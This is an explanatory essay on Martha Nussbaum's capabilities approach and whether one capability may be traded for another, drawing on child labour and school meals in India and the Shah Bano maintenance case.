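# Nussbaum's central capabilities and artificial intelligence: can one capability be traded for another?

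## Nussbaum's ten capabilities, the threshold and what counts as a trade-off

The capabilities approach is a way of thinking about quality of life and social justice that focuses on what each person is actually able to do and to be. Economists have more often focused on how much income people have or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into a partial theory of justice. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and play, and holds that every society owes each of its members at least a threshold level of all ten. She also holds that having plenty of one does not make up for having too little of another.

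That last claim matters for artificial intelligence because a single AI tool can affect several capabilities at once. A robot may keep an older person safe but leave her with fewer human visitors. A tutoring program may raise a pupil's marks while the pupil does less of the thinking. Whether Nussbaum's theory allows such trade-offs depends on what she rules out. Her writings contain at least three different claims that could be read as a ban on trade-offs.

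### Capability and functioning

A functioning is something a person does or is: eating well, reading, voting, enjoying good health. A capability is the real opportunity to do or be that thing, whether or not the person takes it up. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, explains the difference with Sen's example of a person who is starving and another who is fasting. Neither is eating, so their functioning is the same as far as nutrition goes. But only the fasting person could eat, so only that person has the capability to be well nourished.

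Nussbaum wants governments to aim at capabilities and leave people free to choose whether to use them. A policy that made everybody eat would prevent fasting as well as starvation, and she thinks there is a large moral difference between promoting health and promoting the opportunity to be healthy. She allows some exceptions. A state may compel children to attend school, because their adult capabilities depend on it, and it must treat everyone with respect, which she does not think citizens can opt out of.

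Money is a poor measure of capability because two people with equal budgets may have very unequal capabilities. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, sets out Sen's argument for this. A pregnant woman needs more nutrients than other women to be equally healthy, and a wheelchair user needs more resources to get around as easily as someone who walks. In a country that discourages girls from going to school, teaching a girl to read usually costs more than teaching a boy. Personal, social and environmental conditions of this sort are called conversion factors because they affect how much functioning a person can get from a given resource.

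Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later training possible. Internal capabilities are traits and abilities a person has developed, usually with help from family, school and society, such as political skill, self-confidence or critical reasoning. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the political, social and economic conditions that let the person use it. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes it as internal formation combined with external possibility.

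A society owes people combined capabilities, which require both an internal ability and the conditions to use it, and it can fail to provide either. Some states educate citizens well enough to discuss politics but suppress political speech. Others allow free speech but never teach poor children to read or argue, so the freedom is of little use to them. Nussbaum admits that the line between internal and combined capabilities is blurred, because people mostly acquire an ability by using it and may lose it if they have no chance to use it. A tool that takes over an activity could therefore weaken people's ability to do it, even if they remain free to do it themselves.

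### The ten central capabilities

The 2011 list runs as follows.

1. Life: being able to live out a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: freedom of movement, safety from assault (sexual and domestic violence included), and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind in a way that an adequate education has developed, with freedom of expression and religion, and being able to enjoy pleasure and avoid pointless pain.
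5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude or justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and thinking critically about the plan of one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, caring about them and imagining their situation; and having the social bases of self-respect, which include protection from discrimination and humiliation.
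8. Other species: living in a caring relation with animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughter, games and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: on the political side, effective participation, free speech and free association; on the material side, property rights and access to employment on equal terms, freedom from unwarranted search, and work in which one can use practical reason and meet other workers as equals.

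The 2003 article lists the same ten items in nearly the same words, so statements from the two dates concern the same list. Nussbaum treats it as a proposal that critics may contest item by item. To explain why play belongs on it, she points to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework and care, a "double day" that cuts them off from politics, friendship and health. She adds that play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile. By contrast, the ability to whistle a tune while standing on one's head needs no constitutional protection. Human beings can develop countless abilities, including trivial ones and bad ones such as the capacity for cruelty. Deciding which of them a just society should support takes ethical argument, because facts about human nature do not settle the question.

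### Dignity, the threshold and each person as an end

Nussbaum uses the idea of human dignity to guide her selection of capabilities. She concedes that the idea is vague, and she gives it content through its links with respect, equality and agency rather than defining it on its own and deducing the list from it. A theory that counted only contentment could accept that a child with Down syndrome gets no schooling, provided the child was content without it. For Nussbaum, a society that fails to develop the child's mental powers has not respected the child's dignity, even if the child is content. On her account, bad conditions leave the claims of a person's dignity unmet, but they do not destroy the dignity itself.

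A threshold is the minimum level of a central capability that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Nussbaum calls it ample and, within limits, leaves the exact level to each nation's constitution, legislature and the courts that interpret the constitution. They should aim for something "aspirational but not utopian". No country could reach a level set too high, and the duties it created would conflict everywhere, while a government could easily meet a level set too low and still leave people without what dignity demands. Stein's *Nussbaum* (2009), a utilitarian's critique of the theory, cites one limit from Nussbaum's book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which says that a nation that provides free education only up to the age of twelve has failed, whatever its traditions.

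For some capabilities, the threshold requires equality. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, even if half a vote were worth a good deal. For housing, it may be enough that everyone has a decent home, even if the homes are unequal. Nussbaum leaves open whether rich and poor nations should share one threshold. *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, an article on the capability threshold, attributes to her the view that all nations currently fall short, and Nussbaum (2014) describes the list as a blueprint.

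Nussbaum holds that having a capability now is not enough, and that it also matters how far a person can count on keeping it. She takes this idea, capability security, from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's book *Disadvantage*. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. While Vasanti depended on a loan from her brothers, she had opportunities for work and health, but the brothers could call in the loan or turn her out of the house at any time. After a later loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, she could rely on those opportunities. Nussbaum treats this security as objective, so a government would not provide it merely by persuading people they were safe.

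The threshold applies to each person separately. Under what Nussbaum calls the principle of each person as an end, the aim is to secure capabilities for every individual, and a government may not use anyone merely as a means to develop the capabilities of other people or of society as a whole. Governments that support "the family" as a single unit can miss a wife or daughter who gets less than her share, and Nussbaum complains in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that societies too often fail to treat women as ends in their own right. Averages over larger groups also hide people who get less. Many poor residents of Gujarat take pride in the state's economic development although they gain little from it, and their pride does not reduce what the state owes them.

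Nussbaum calls practical reason and affiliation architectonic, meaning that they organise the other eight capabilities and run through all of them. Practical reason organises the others because planning a life largely consists of choosing among the activities they make possible. It runs through them because help is defective if the recipient has no say in it. A state that feeds people well but gives them no part in decisions about their own health and food looks after them as if they were infants. Affiliation works in a similar way. A jobs policy is inadequate if it ignores relationships at work, and so is health care that violates privacy and intimacy.

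Exchanging one capability for another is not simple, because giving up some of the first can diminish the second. Suppose a programme improved people's health by taking every decision about it out of their hands. They would have less practical reason in return for better health, but on Nussbaum's account the health capability would itself be worth less, because choice is part of having it in a dignified form. She does not conclude that practical reason and affiliation outrank the other capabilities. A society that protected both while its members went hungry would still fail them on bodily health.

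### Three meanings of "no trade-offs"

A trade-off means accepting less of one capability to gain more of another, or less for one person to gain more for someone else. Nussbaum makes three claims that count against trade-offs. The first, non-substitution, is that a large amount of one capability does not meet the need for another. The second, the threshold claim, is that leaving anyone below a threshold is unjust, whatever others gain. The third, incommensurability, is that no common scale can measure the different goods without distortion.

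Non-substitution, the threshold claim and incommensurability are easy to confuse, but a school examination can show how they differ. Suppose every pupil must pass each of ten papers, all marked out of 100. A 95 in history cannot make up for a 30 in mathematics, so there is no substitution between papers. Other pupils' high marks cannot turn one pupil's fail into a pass, so the minimum holds for each pupil separately. Yet all the marks are on one scale and can be added up, so non-substitution and the threshold claim can both hold without incommensurability. Incommensurability can also hold without the other two. Someone might think that health and free speech share no common measure and still let a parliament decide how much of each to give up, with no guaranteed minimum for anybody.

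Nussbaum's texts from 2000 are relevant mainly to the threshold. In *Women and Human Development*, she writes that societies should choose institutions "at least in part" with a view to promoting a threshold level of the capabilities. Alexander Kaufman, a critic Stein discusses, suggests that this phrase gives the threshold less than absolute priority. Stein disagrees, and the book's next sentence supports him. Nussbaum says there that reaching the threshold may not be enough for justice, so "in part" leaves room for further demands without weakening the demand to promote the threshold.

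The other text of that year, Nussbaum's *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), is more guarded. It separates an "obvious question", what we should do, from a "tragic question", whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Where some policies violate a fundamental entitlement and others do not, Nussbaum finds "an extremely strong case" for ruling out those that do, which is slightly weaker than an absolute prohibition. Stein also finds in this article a distinction between incommensurable and incomparable goods, since a person may still be able to choose well between goods that lack a common scale.

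Nussbaum's language is firmer by 2003. A society that fails to guarantee all ten capabilities at an appropriate level is not fully just "whatever its level of opulence", and if it neglects one capability for the sake of the rest, it "has shortchanged its citizens". She argues that willingness to pay does not measure how serious such a loss is. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little to keep the vote, and some would want payment for using it. By that measure, a helmet law would be a greater loss than losing the vote. She thinks the vote matters more because it is an entitlement of justice, and taking it away is a different kind of loss, one that no citizen should have to bear. On incommensurability, she mostly endorses Sen in the 2003 article. He had argued that the economist's notion of utility cannot capture the "heterogeneity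 and noncommensurability" of the things development is for.

All three claims appear in *Frontiers of Justice*, as does the sentence that most readers have in mind when they say that Nussbaum forbids trade-offs. In a passage that Stein quotes at length, Nussbaum says that all ten capabilities are minimum requirements of justice, "at least up to the threshold level", and that "the theory does not countenance intuitionistic balancing or trade-offs among them". (Intuitionistic balancing means weighing principles against one another case by case, with no fixed order of priority.) She adds that a nation in desperate circumstances may be unable to secure all ten. Full justice has then not been done, and what to do next is "a purely practical question" rather than a question of justice.

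In context, the sentence is a claim about when a society counts as just, and it means that no surplus elsewhere can make a shortfall acceptable. It doesn't cover what an official should do when they cannot prevent every shortfall, and it doesn't rule out exchanges that leave everyone above every threshold. Nussbaum rejects substitution more plainly in other parts of the book, writing that "no entitlement can substitute for any other" and that the capabilities are "radically nonfungible". She also applies the threshold to each person, arguing that governments should reject policies that benefit a group unless they deliver the central capabilities to every member.

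The clearest example of non-substitution is in *Creating Capabilities* (2011). If a government violates a constitutional protection of religious freedom, its citizens have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other capability, and a cash payment would not restore what they have lost. In an undated submission to the US government's review of regulation, Nussbaum imagines a Supreme Court that tried to deliver religious liberty by giving people a very large amount of something else, such as voting rights, and says anyone would protest. The submission also condemns treating health and free speech as two sources of a single thing called utility. *Creating Capabilities* likewise says that the central capabilities "cannot without distortion be reduced to a single numerical scale".

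### Which exchanges the theory forbids

Stein argues that Nussbaum's explanation of the ban is muddled. Nussbaum writes as if the ban followed from the capabilities' being different in kind, but it depends mostly on the threshold and on the direction of the trade. In one of her examples from *Frontiers of Justice*, a society should not give up on emotional health to gain a great deal of employment opportunity. Stein agrees that the theory forbids this where it pushes people below the threshold of emotional health. But the theory would equally require a society to give up some emotional health above the threshold if that were the way to raise employment opportunity that was below its threshold. A similar rule would apply within a single capability, for instance where extra hospital care for the already healthy competes with basic care for the sick. There are four cases, because the loss and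 the gain can each fall above or below the threshold.

| What someone gives up | What someone gains | Where Nussbaum's theory stands |
|---|---|---|
| A margin above a threshold | An improvement below a threshold | Justice requires the exchange, on Stein's reading |
| Part of what the threshold guarantees | A margin above a threshold | Unjust, however large the gain |
| Part of what the threshold guarantees | An improvement below a threshold | Every option wrongs someone; she gives no general rule for choosing |
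| A margin above a threshold | A margin above a threshold | No position |

Stein also argues that Nussbaum has in effect placed the capabilities on a single scale and made them commensurable, since every claim below a threshold takes priority over every claim above one. This is harder to accept, because a priority rule determines which claim comes first without determining how much of one good equals how much of another, and Nussbaum denies that a "single quantitative standard" exists. Stein's more modest point still holds, that to judge whether an exchange is unjust, we should look first at where the thresholds lie and only then at whether the goods are alike.

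### What Nussbaum leaves open

All this still allows for temporary priorities, and Nussbaum says in 2003 that a government that cannot do everything at once may have to put some capabilities ahead of others for a while. In 2011 she adds reasons for choosing which, using two terms from Wolff and De-Shalit. A fertile functioning tends to bring other capabilities with it, and a corrosive disadvantage is a deprivation that spreads into other parts of life. For Vasanti, access to credit was fertile because it let her stay away from her husband, earn a living and take part in politics. Domestic violence was corrosive because it damaged her health, her friendships and her ability to plan. A state with little money might reasonably start with credit, or might make primary schooling equal for everyone before it can offer secondary schooling to all. People who have to wait still have a claim to the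 capabilities they lack.

Nussbaum also thinks that people can sometimes rank their options even in a tragic conflict, where every available choice wrongs someone. Here she differs slightly from Sen, who uses such cases to argue against economists' demand for a complete ranking of all possible states of affairs. She shares his doubts about complete rankings, but she thinks one option can still be better than the rest when all of them involve a wrong. An official may know which policy to choose and still owe something to the people it fails.

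Nussbaum takes no position on inequality above the threshold. Some philosophers demand strict equality there, while John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allowed inequalities only where they raise the position of the worst-off. Her theory as it stands is compatible with either view, because she offers it as a necessary condition of justice and not as a complete account. She has therefore not tried to settle whether an AI product may reduce its users' leisure and somewhat improve their health when everyone stays comfortably above both thresholds.

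### Sen's refusal of a list

Like Nussbaum, Sen thinks that a good life has several distinct elements and that a single measure distorts them, but he does not supply a fixed list or a threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a capability theory of justice needs a metric for identifying valuable capabilities and a rule for distributing them. Nussbaum provides both. Sen mainly uses capabilities to compare how well people live in different places, and for that purpose a researcher can choose whichever capabilities suit the comparison.

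Sen is also reluctant on principle. As Nussbaum reports it, he wants citizens to settle the list through democratic discussion and worries that entitlements drawn up in advance would inhibit them. She replies that freedom in general cannot be the goal of a theory of justice, because freedoms conflict. A company's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to breathe clean air, and large campaign donations by the rich reduce the value of a poor person's vote. Some freedoms are also bad in themselves, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty. When she put this to Sen at a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good although people can misuse it, much as male strength is good although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because the freedom to rape is unjust by definition.

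Nussbaum's argument against Sen is the stronger one, at least when the task is to say that a society has wronged someone. Without some account of which capabilities people are entitled to, nobody can tell a violated entitlement from an unmet wish. But she also leaves open part of what she criticizes Sen for leaving open. Whether trading one capability for another is unjust depends on where the threshold lies, and she lets each nation's courts and legislature set the exact level, with only a few fixed limits. Two countries could agree on all ten capabilities and still disagree about whether a particular loss of privacy, schooling or human company takes anyone below the threshold.

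Sen and Nussbaum disagree more sharply about gains to other people. Sen treats equality as "one consideration among many", as Stein quotes him, and is willing to combine it with concern for the total benefit. On that view, a large enough gain for many people could in principle justify a loss to a few. Nussbaum would first ask whether the loss takes any of those few below a threshold. If it does, no gain to others, however large, can make the result just.

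## Children who must work instead of going to school

Nussbaum's main example of a conflict between capabilities comes from Gujarat, India, where she writes that some poor parents may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family could not survive without the children's wages. A girl who works loses her education, but if she goes to school, she and her family may go hungry. Nussbaum calls this tragic because every choice wrongs someone.

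The girl's wages also feed her parents and siblings. A study that measured only the household's total income could count her work as a gain, even though she alone lost her schooling. Nussbaum's principle of each person as an end rules out that way of counting. Nussbaum also regards the destruction of a child's capabilities as particularly grave and thinks it should be off-limits. But hunger would damage the girl's health, so her parents cannot protect her simply by sending her to school.

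### Two questions about one choice

In a passage of *The Costs of Tragedy* that Stein quotes, Nussbaum reports that economists and policy makers who hear about the capabilities approach usually ask first how to make trade-offs when a society cannot give people every capability on the list. This is a version of the obvious question, what to do. Nussbaum thinks they should also ask the tragic question, whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing.

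The girl's parents cannot avoid the obvious question of what to do, because she will spend tomorrow either at work or in school. They might decide that she should work, and they might be right, but the answer to the tragic question, whether any of their options is free from serious moral wrongdoing, could still be no.

Nussbaum keeps the two questions apart because she thinks losing an entitlement, such as the vote, is different in kind from other losses. The girl is entitled to both enough food and an education, and she loses one of them either way. A family that skips a festival to buy a goat also loses something, perhaps painfully, but nobody owed the family a festival. Putting a high price on the girl's lost schooling would reflect how much she has lost, but not that she was entitled to it. She is still entitled to it even if her wages are worth more than the lessons.

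It is less clear who has done wrong. Parents who keep a daughter at work so that the family can eat hardly seem to be wrongdoers. In his post *A "Tragic Question" of Academic Life*, the philosopher John Schwenkler recommends asking the tragic question, but in the comments he rejects Nussbaum's view that facing it means seeing the wrongdoing as inescapable. Nussbaum does not need that view in the case of the Indian family. Her *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015) describes people who go without their entitlements as victims of injustice. A state can do the girl an injustice by leaving her without a school she can afford to attend, even if her parents have chosen as well as anyone could.

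### What cost-benefit analysis leaves out

Cost-benefit analysis estimates the gains and losses of each option, usually in money, and compares the totals. Nussbaum accepts that it helps with the obvious question, but she objects that it cannot be used to pose or answer the tragic question, and that it often hides a tragic situation by suggesting that the obvious question is the only one. Suppose an analyst found that a year of the girl's wages was worth 10,000 rupees to her family, and that a year of school would add 8,000 rupees to her later earnings. The analysis would favour work by 2,000 rupees. If the figures were reversed, it would favour school by the same amount, but in both cases it would leave out the fact that the family should never have faced the choice.

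An economist could fairly reply that a good analysis would look for a third option. If the state could feed the girl at school and let her attend outside working hours, and the benefits exceeded the costs, the economist would recommend the programme and Nussbaum would agree. If the costs exceeded the benefits, the economist would advise against it, but Nussbaum would say that the girl still had a claim to both food and schooling.

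Nussbaum accepts cost-benefit analysis only within limits. Stein reports that she rejects both utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and the maximisation of wealth as guides to the analysis. She also denies that cost-benefit analysis presupposes a common measure for all goods. Stein finds this hard to believe, since he takes the method to be exactly a reduction of competing options to one scale. An official can list a policy's consequences in separate columns, such as children enrolled and rupees spent, without converting one into the other. But Nussbaum also wants to know how the costs and benefits "balance out", which requires some way of comparing the columns, and she doesn't supply one.

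### Eteocles and the ranking of bad options

Nussbaum disagrees with Sen's view that nobody can rank the options in a tragic case. Her example is Eteocles in Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, who must either kill his brother or accept the destruction of the whole city. Losing the city would clearly be worse, but killing his brother is still a horrible wrong.

An Indian family might starve within weeks without its daughter's wages, and then keeping her at work is clearly less bad than sending her to school. Another family might be able to eat without the wages, but so poorly that a younger brother would often be ill. As Sen expects, there may be no definite answer to how much illness would outweigh two years of his sister's schooling. Both families face a tragic conflict in Nussbaum's sense, because each option leaves a child without something justice requires.

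### Changing the conditions that force the choice

For Nussbaum, the main practical reason to ask the tragic question is that it leads people to look for ways to make such choices rarer. Schwenkler quotes Nussbaum's example from when she was an assistant professor at Harvard. The philosophy department began its colloquia at 5 p.m., when the child care centres closed, so parents had to let down either their colleagues or their children. Simple changes to the timetable would have solved the problem, but most men of that generation had never thought about it, and the parents felt unable to mention it. Then Robert Nozick, who had tenure, stood up during a lecture that had run past six and said he had to collect his son from hockey practice.

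Nussbaum blames these "minitragedies" on obtuseness, and she thinks that many larger conflicts also come from stupidity, selfishness, laziness or malice. Such conflicts are common in rich countries. Some American welfare rules, for example, require a poor single mother to take full-time work even when she cannot get good child care. Public child care and family leave could prevent that conflict, but they cost money, as does feeding every schoolchild in India. Moving a colloquium costs almost nothing, so the Harvard example is an easy case for her argument.

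Van Domselaar (2014) questions Nussbaum's optimism in *The fragility of rightness*, a Dutch thesis on how judges decide cases, arguing that even the best institutions cannot prevent every conflict between capabilities. Some conflicts arise from human nature, the state of technology or lack of time, and others from features of institutions that nobody can change at the moment of choice. Nussbaum distrusts this kind of pessimism. She accused the philosopher Bernard Williams, who doubted that theory could overcome tragedy, of offering "a recipe for social lassitude".

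However, Nussbaum says in *Creating Capabilities* only that there will "usually" be some way to work towards a future without the conflict, provided the list of capabilities is wise and the thresholds are reasonable. Her main evidence is the Indian state of Kerala.

### Did school meals end the conflict in Kerala?

Nussbaum wrote in 2011 that Kerala, though a relatively poor state, resolved the parents' dilemma with flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that "more than offset" the pupils' lost wages. She says the programme virtually wiped out illiteracy there. The Supreme Court of India saw that a poor state could solve the problem and made the meal mandatory in all government schools.

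In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, she says instead that Tamil Nadu pioneered the meal and Kerala adopted it. She calls the meal an incentive for parents to choose school over wage labour, and doesn't repeat her claim that it made up for the whole wage. She also gives some of the credit to reduced corruption. States that combined these measures had come close to full enrolment in elementary school and were moving rapidly towards universal secondary enrolment. The Supreme Court began requiring the meals in 2001, with calorie and protein guidelines that are updated from time to time.

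The later version is easier to believe. Suppose a girl earns 30 rupees a day and her family spends 10 rupees on her lunch. If she stops work and eats at school, the family saves 10 rupees but loses 30, and her siblings cannot eat her school lunch. The meal alone would make up for her lost wage only if she earned no more than her lunch cost. Flexible hours could help more. If she went to school in the morning and still earned 20 rupees in the afternoon, the family would lose 10 rupees in wages and save 10 on lunch, so it would break even. Nussbaum gives no figures for real wages or for the value of the meal. Older children can usually earn more, so a free lunch is less likely to cover their lost wages.

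Flexible school hours may also leave a child both studying and working. A girl who goes straight from the classroom to the fields has a double day, much like the women Nussbaum discusses when she defends play. She can learn to read and her family can eat, which is a great improvement, but she may have little time to play or rest.

Enrolment and literacy figures would not settle the matter either. A girl on the school register may be absent at harvest time, and an adult who can read may have left school long before reaching Nussbaum's threshold, which requires free schooling beyond age twelve. Kerala and Tamil Nadu also made several changes at once, so their success doesn't show how much the meals contributed. Nussbaum cites no comparison of attendance, child labour or nutrition between similar schools with and without the meal.

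The Supreme Court's order also did not end the conflict across India. According to Nussbaum, the country made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010, nine years after the court's first order on meals, but could not yet fulfill it in practice because of miserable facilities and corrupt teachers. Parents who had to choose between a wage and a school like that had good reason to hesitate, even if the school served a free lunch.

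Her evidence does support the narrower conclusion that officials elsewhere in India cannot excuse empty classrooms by saying that poverty makes child labour inevitable, since a relatively poor state could enrol nearly all its young children. Whether the meals made up for each family's lost wages is a separate question, and Nussbaum's theory requires an answer for each child.

### Choosing where to intervene

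A state with little money has to decide which conditions to change first. Nussbaum recommends looking for the fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages that Wolff and De-Shalit describe. Their example of a fertile functioning is affiliation, which helps people develop many other capabilities. Nussbaum finds the idea plausible but says they don't make clear whether the benefits come from having relationships or from being able to form them. She adds that education often opens up many kinds of options, and that owning land can protect a woman from domestic violence by giving her a way to leave. A functioning that is fertile in one place may not be fertile in another.

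The girl's work looks like a corrosive disadvantage if it deprives her of an education and, later, of better jobs and a say in politics. School meals and flexible school hours would address this directly. A loan to her mother, like Vasanti's from SEWA, might raise the adults' earnings enough that they no longer need hers. But if her parents keep her at home because the teacher rarely turns up, neither meals nor a loan will help much. An official would have to find out why children in that district are missing school before deciding what to fund.

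Nussbaum thinks that putting scarce resources into an especially fertile capability is often the best way to prepare a future without tragic choices. This favours people whose gains will spread. A seven-year-old who starts school now may benefit for the rest of her life, while a fifteen-year-old who has worked since the age of eight may gain less from a year of catching up. A government that pays for the younger child first ranks their claims by how much good each school place will do. This is close to the benefit-maximising reasoning that Stein finds in Nussbaum's policy choices, though Nussbaum never adopts it as a principle. Nussbaum can accept the ranking as an answer to the "obvious question" of what to do, but the state would still owe the fifteen-year-old an education.

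### The parents who have to choose today

Reform often comes too late for the family whose predicament prompted it. In *Tragedy as an Independent Real-World Phenomenon*, Polidori (2023) calls conditions locally inescapable when people cannot change them at a given time but could change them over time. Poverty and rigid school hours are locally inescapable for the girl's parents. If the state starts serving meals four years from now, a child who is now three will benefit, but a girl who is now twelve will probably have left school for good.

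Nussbaum says officials should move people closer to the threshold at once, even if they cannot yet lift them above it. She gives the parents much less help, leaving them to judge for themselves how hungry the family must be before the girl's work becomes the lesser wrong.

Nussbaum's argument affects how the state should treat these parents. She allows governments to make schooling compulsory, but a government that fined the parents for truancy without replacing the girl's wage would protect her education by leaving her with less to eat. If the girl goes to work, she still has a claim on the government for an education, even though her parents made the choice. Meeting that claim might mean evening classes now or a school place when the family can spare her.

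### Can a threshold be realistic if nobody weighs costs?

Nussbaum's argument assumes that a nation has set its thresholds correctly. If the education threshold were a university degree for everyone, almost every poor family would face a tragic conflict that no amount of ingenuity could resolve. If it were two years of primary school, the girl could still go out to work at the age of nine, but this would no longer count as a tragic conflict. Nussbaum recognises the danger of setting thresholds too high in *The Costs of Tragedy*. In a passage that Stein quotes, she says that when some options violate an entitlement and others do not, almost the only reason to keep one that does is a suspicion that the list is badly constructed or the levels are too high.

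A conflict that persists could therefore mean either that society has failed or that the threshold is too high, and someone has to judge which. Stein objects that Nussbaum considers cost when she sets thresholds but ignores the cost of meeting them afterwards. He quotes her advice to set each one "with an eye to the other capabilities". It is hard to see how a government could follow this advice without weighing costs. For example, before it promises ten years of free schooling, it has to ask whether it could still afford to run its clinics.

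Weighing costs first and refusing to weigh them later is not inconsistent in itself. A man considering a promise to pay his niece's school fees may check what he can afford. Once he has promised, he can't stop paying just because he would rather buy a motorcycle. But the niece had no claim to the money before he promised, whereas Nussbaum bases the Indian girl's claim on her dignity, which she has whatever her country's constitution guarantees. If the cost of schools helps determine what dignity requires, a poor country may owe its children less than a rich one owes its own.

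In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum argues that rich nations have a moral obligation to help poorer ones, and that no nation should have to set a lower threshold than another because it lacks resources that richer countries could supply. She qualifies this because aid can bypass a country's own democratic choices, and because the economist Angus Deaton argues that in most cases it does more harm than good.

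Nussbaum approves of India's decision to guarantee schooling before the country could provide it, because a few states, including Kerala, had already shown that it was possible. On this view, the cost is a difficulty to overcome with time and effort, and the government may not stop just because the next school place costs more than it returns. This departs from cost-benefit analysis, but it depends on having an example like Kerala. Where no comparable place has succeeded, Nussbaum says that people don't know what they can do until they try, and she asks who in 1970 would have predicted that same-sex marriage would be legal in the United States by 2015. But legalising same-sex marriage took very little public money, while secondary schooling for every child takes a great deal, some of which could have gone to health or housing. A government therefore has to weigh those costs when it sets the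 threshold, even if it may not weigh them again when a particular child asks for a school place.

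## Religious law against women's equality: the Shah Bano case

Poverty forced the Indian girl's family to choose between her wages and her schooling, so money and better timetables could ease the conflict. A conflict between religious freedom and women's equality can persist even in a rich country, because some religious laws give women less than men by design. Nussbaum's *The Role of Religion*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000), opens with this dilemma. Liberal democracies treat religious liberty as one of the most important things a government protects, but they also protect education, work outside the home and the right to inherit property, which religions do not always support. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes religious freedom as well as women's equality and property rights, so a government that limits one to protect the others seems to make the kind of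 trade she forbids.

The problem is acute in India, where a person's religion determines which law governs their marriage, divorce and inheritance. Chibber's *Charting a New Path Toward Gender Equality in India* finds that all of these "personal laws", including Hindu law, favour men.

### Shah Bano's claim

The best-known case is the Supreme Court of India's *Mohd. Ahmed Khan vs. Shah Bano Begum and Ors* (1985). Khan, a lawyer, married Shah Bano in 1932, and they had five children. In 1975 he drove her out of the house. He paid her 200 rupees a month for about two years and then stopped. In April 1978 she asked a magistrate in Indore to order Khan to pay her 500 rupees a month, the most the law allowed, and said he earned about 60,000 rupees a year.

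That November Khan divorced her by talaq, the declaration by which a Muslim husband can end a marriage, and argued that he owed her nothing more. He had deposited 3,000 rupees in court as her mahr, a sum a Muslim husband owes his wife because of the marriage. He said Muslim law required him to support her only during iddat, a waiting period of about three months after the divorce. The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month. The High Court raised this to 179.20 rupees, less than 4 per cent of the income she said he had, and Khan appealed.

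Five Supreme Court judges dismissed Khan's appeal. Section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure required anyone with sufficient means to support a wife who could not support herself, and it defined "wife" to include a divorced woman who had not remarried. It applied to people of every religion. A magistrate had to cancel the order if the woman had already received everything her personal law made payable on divorce, which might have helped Khan, but the judges held that mahr did not count. They reasoned that a husband owes mahr as a mark of respect for his wife, so it is not a sum payable on divorce.

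The judges also said that section 125 would override personal law if the two conflicted, which was enough to decide the case. But they also argued that there was no conflict, because the Quran itself tells husbands to provide for divorced wives. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, which supported Khan, replied that the verse addressed only the especially pious. The Board also thought that a destitute divorced woman should turn to her relatives, including nephews and cousins. The judges called this a most unreasonable view of law and of life. They ended by regretting that India had no uniform civil code. They thought such a code, a single family law for all citizens, would remove "disparate loyalties".

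Many Muslims were angry. In a July debate in the Parliament of India (1985), one member complained that the Court had been overriding Muslim personal law since 1979 despite the clear protection Parliament had given it. Some feminists worried about how the case was being used. Kishwar (1986) wrote in *Pro Women Or Anti Muslim?* that self-appointed Hindu reformers had seized on the issue, as the chief justice had framed it, to whip up hysteria against Muslims. She thought men of different communities were once again using women to settle scores with each other.

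### How the courts read the 1986 Act

Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986. It entitled a divorced woman to "a reasonable and fair provision and maintenance" from her former husband within the iddat period. If she could not support herself afterwards, a magistrate could order the relatives who would inherit from her to pay. If they had no money, the duty passed to the state Wakf Board, which manages Muslim charitable endowments.

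Danial Latifi, who had been Shah Bano's lawyer, challenged the Act. In *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India* (2001), the Supreme Court of India upheld it by interpreting it in a way its supporters had not intended. The judges read "within the iddat period" as a deadline. A husband had about three months to provide for his former wife, and that provision had to last for the rest of her life unless she remarried. The judges noted that the Act referred to both provision and maintenance, but its section on relatives mentioned only maintenance, so provision had to be the husband's own duty. They admitted it might look "ironical" that a law meant to reverse the Shah Bano ruling had codified its reasoning.

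This reading is strained, because the judges themselves wrote that the Act's purpose appeared to be to let husbands avoid paying after iddat. But they had a strong reason to adopt it, since Indian courts prefer a reading that keeps a law valid when one is available. If the Act had meant what the Board said, Muslim women would have lost a claim on their former husbands that Hindu, Christian and Parsi women kept, and the Act would probably have violated the constitution's guarantee of equality.

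Nath (2013) argues that since 1985 the Indian state has moved away from putting either religious autonomy or gender equality first and has tried to accommodate both. That describes the 2001 ruling well, but the ruling came fifteen years after the Act. In the meantime the High Courts disagreed. Some required husbands to provide for their ex-wives' future and others ended husbands' liability with iddat, so what a divorced woman received could depend on where she lived.

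Some judges also thought that the Act had replaced section 125 for Muslims. The Supreme Court of India (2024) rejected this in the case of Mohd Abdul Samad, who had challenged an order to pay his former wife 10,000 rupees a month while her claim was pending. A divorced Muslim woman may now use section 125, the 1986 Act or both. A payment under personal law cancels her claim under section 125 only if a court finds that it gives her enough to live on and covers her future needs. India replaced the Code of Criminal Procedure that July, but Scroll.in's *Divorced Muslim women can claim maintenance under CrPC, rules Supreme Court* reports that the old code still governs cases filed before the change.

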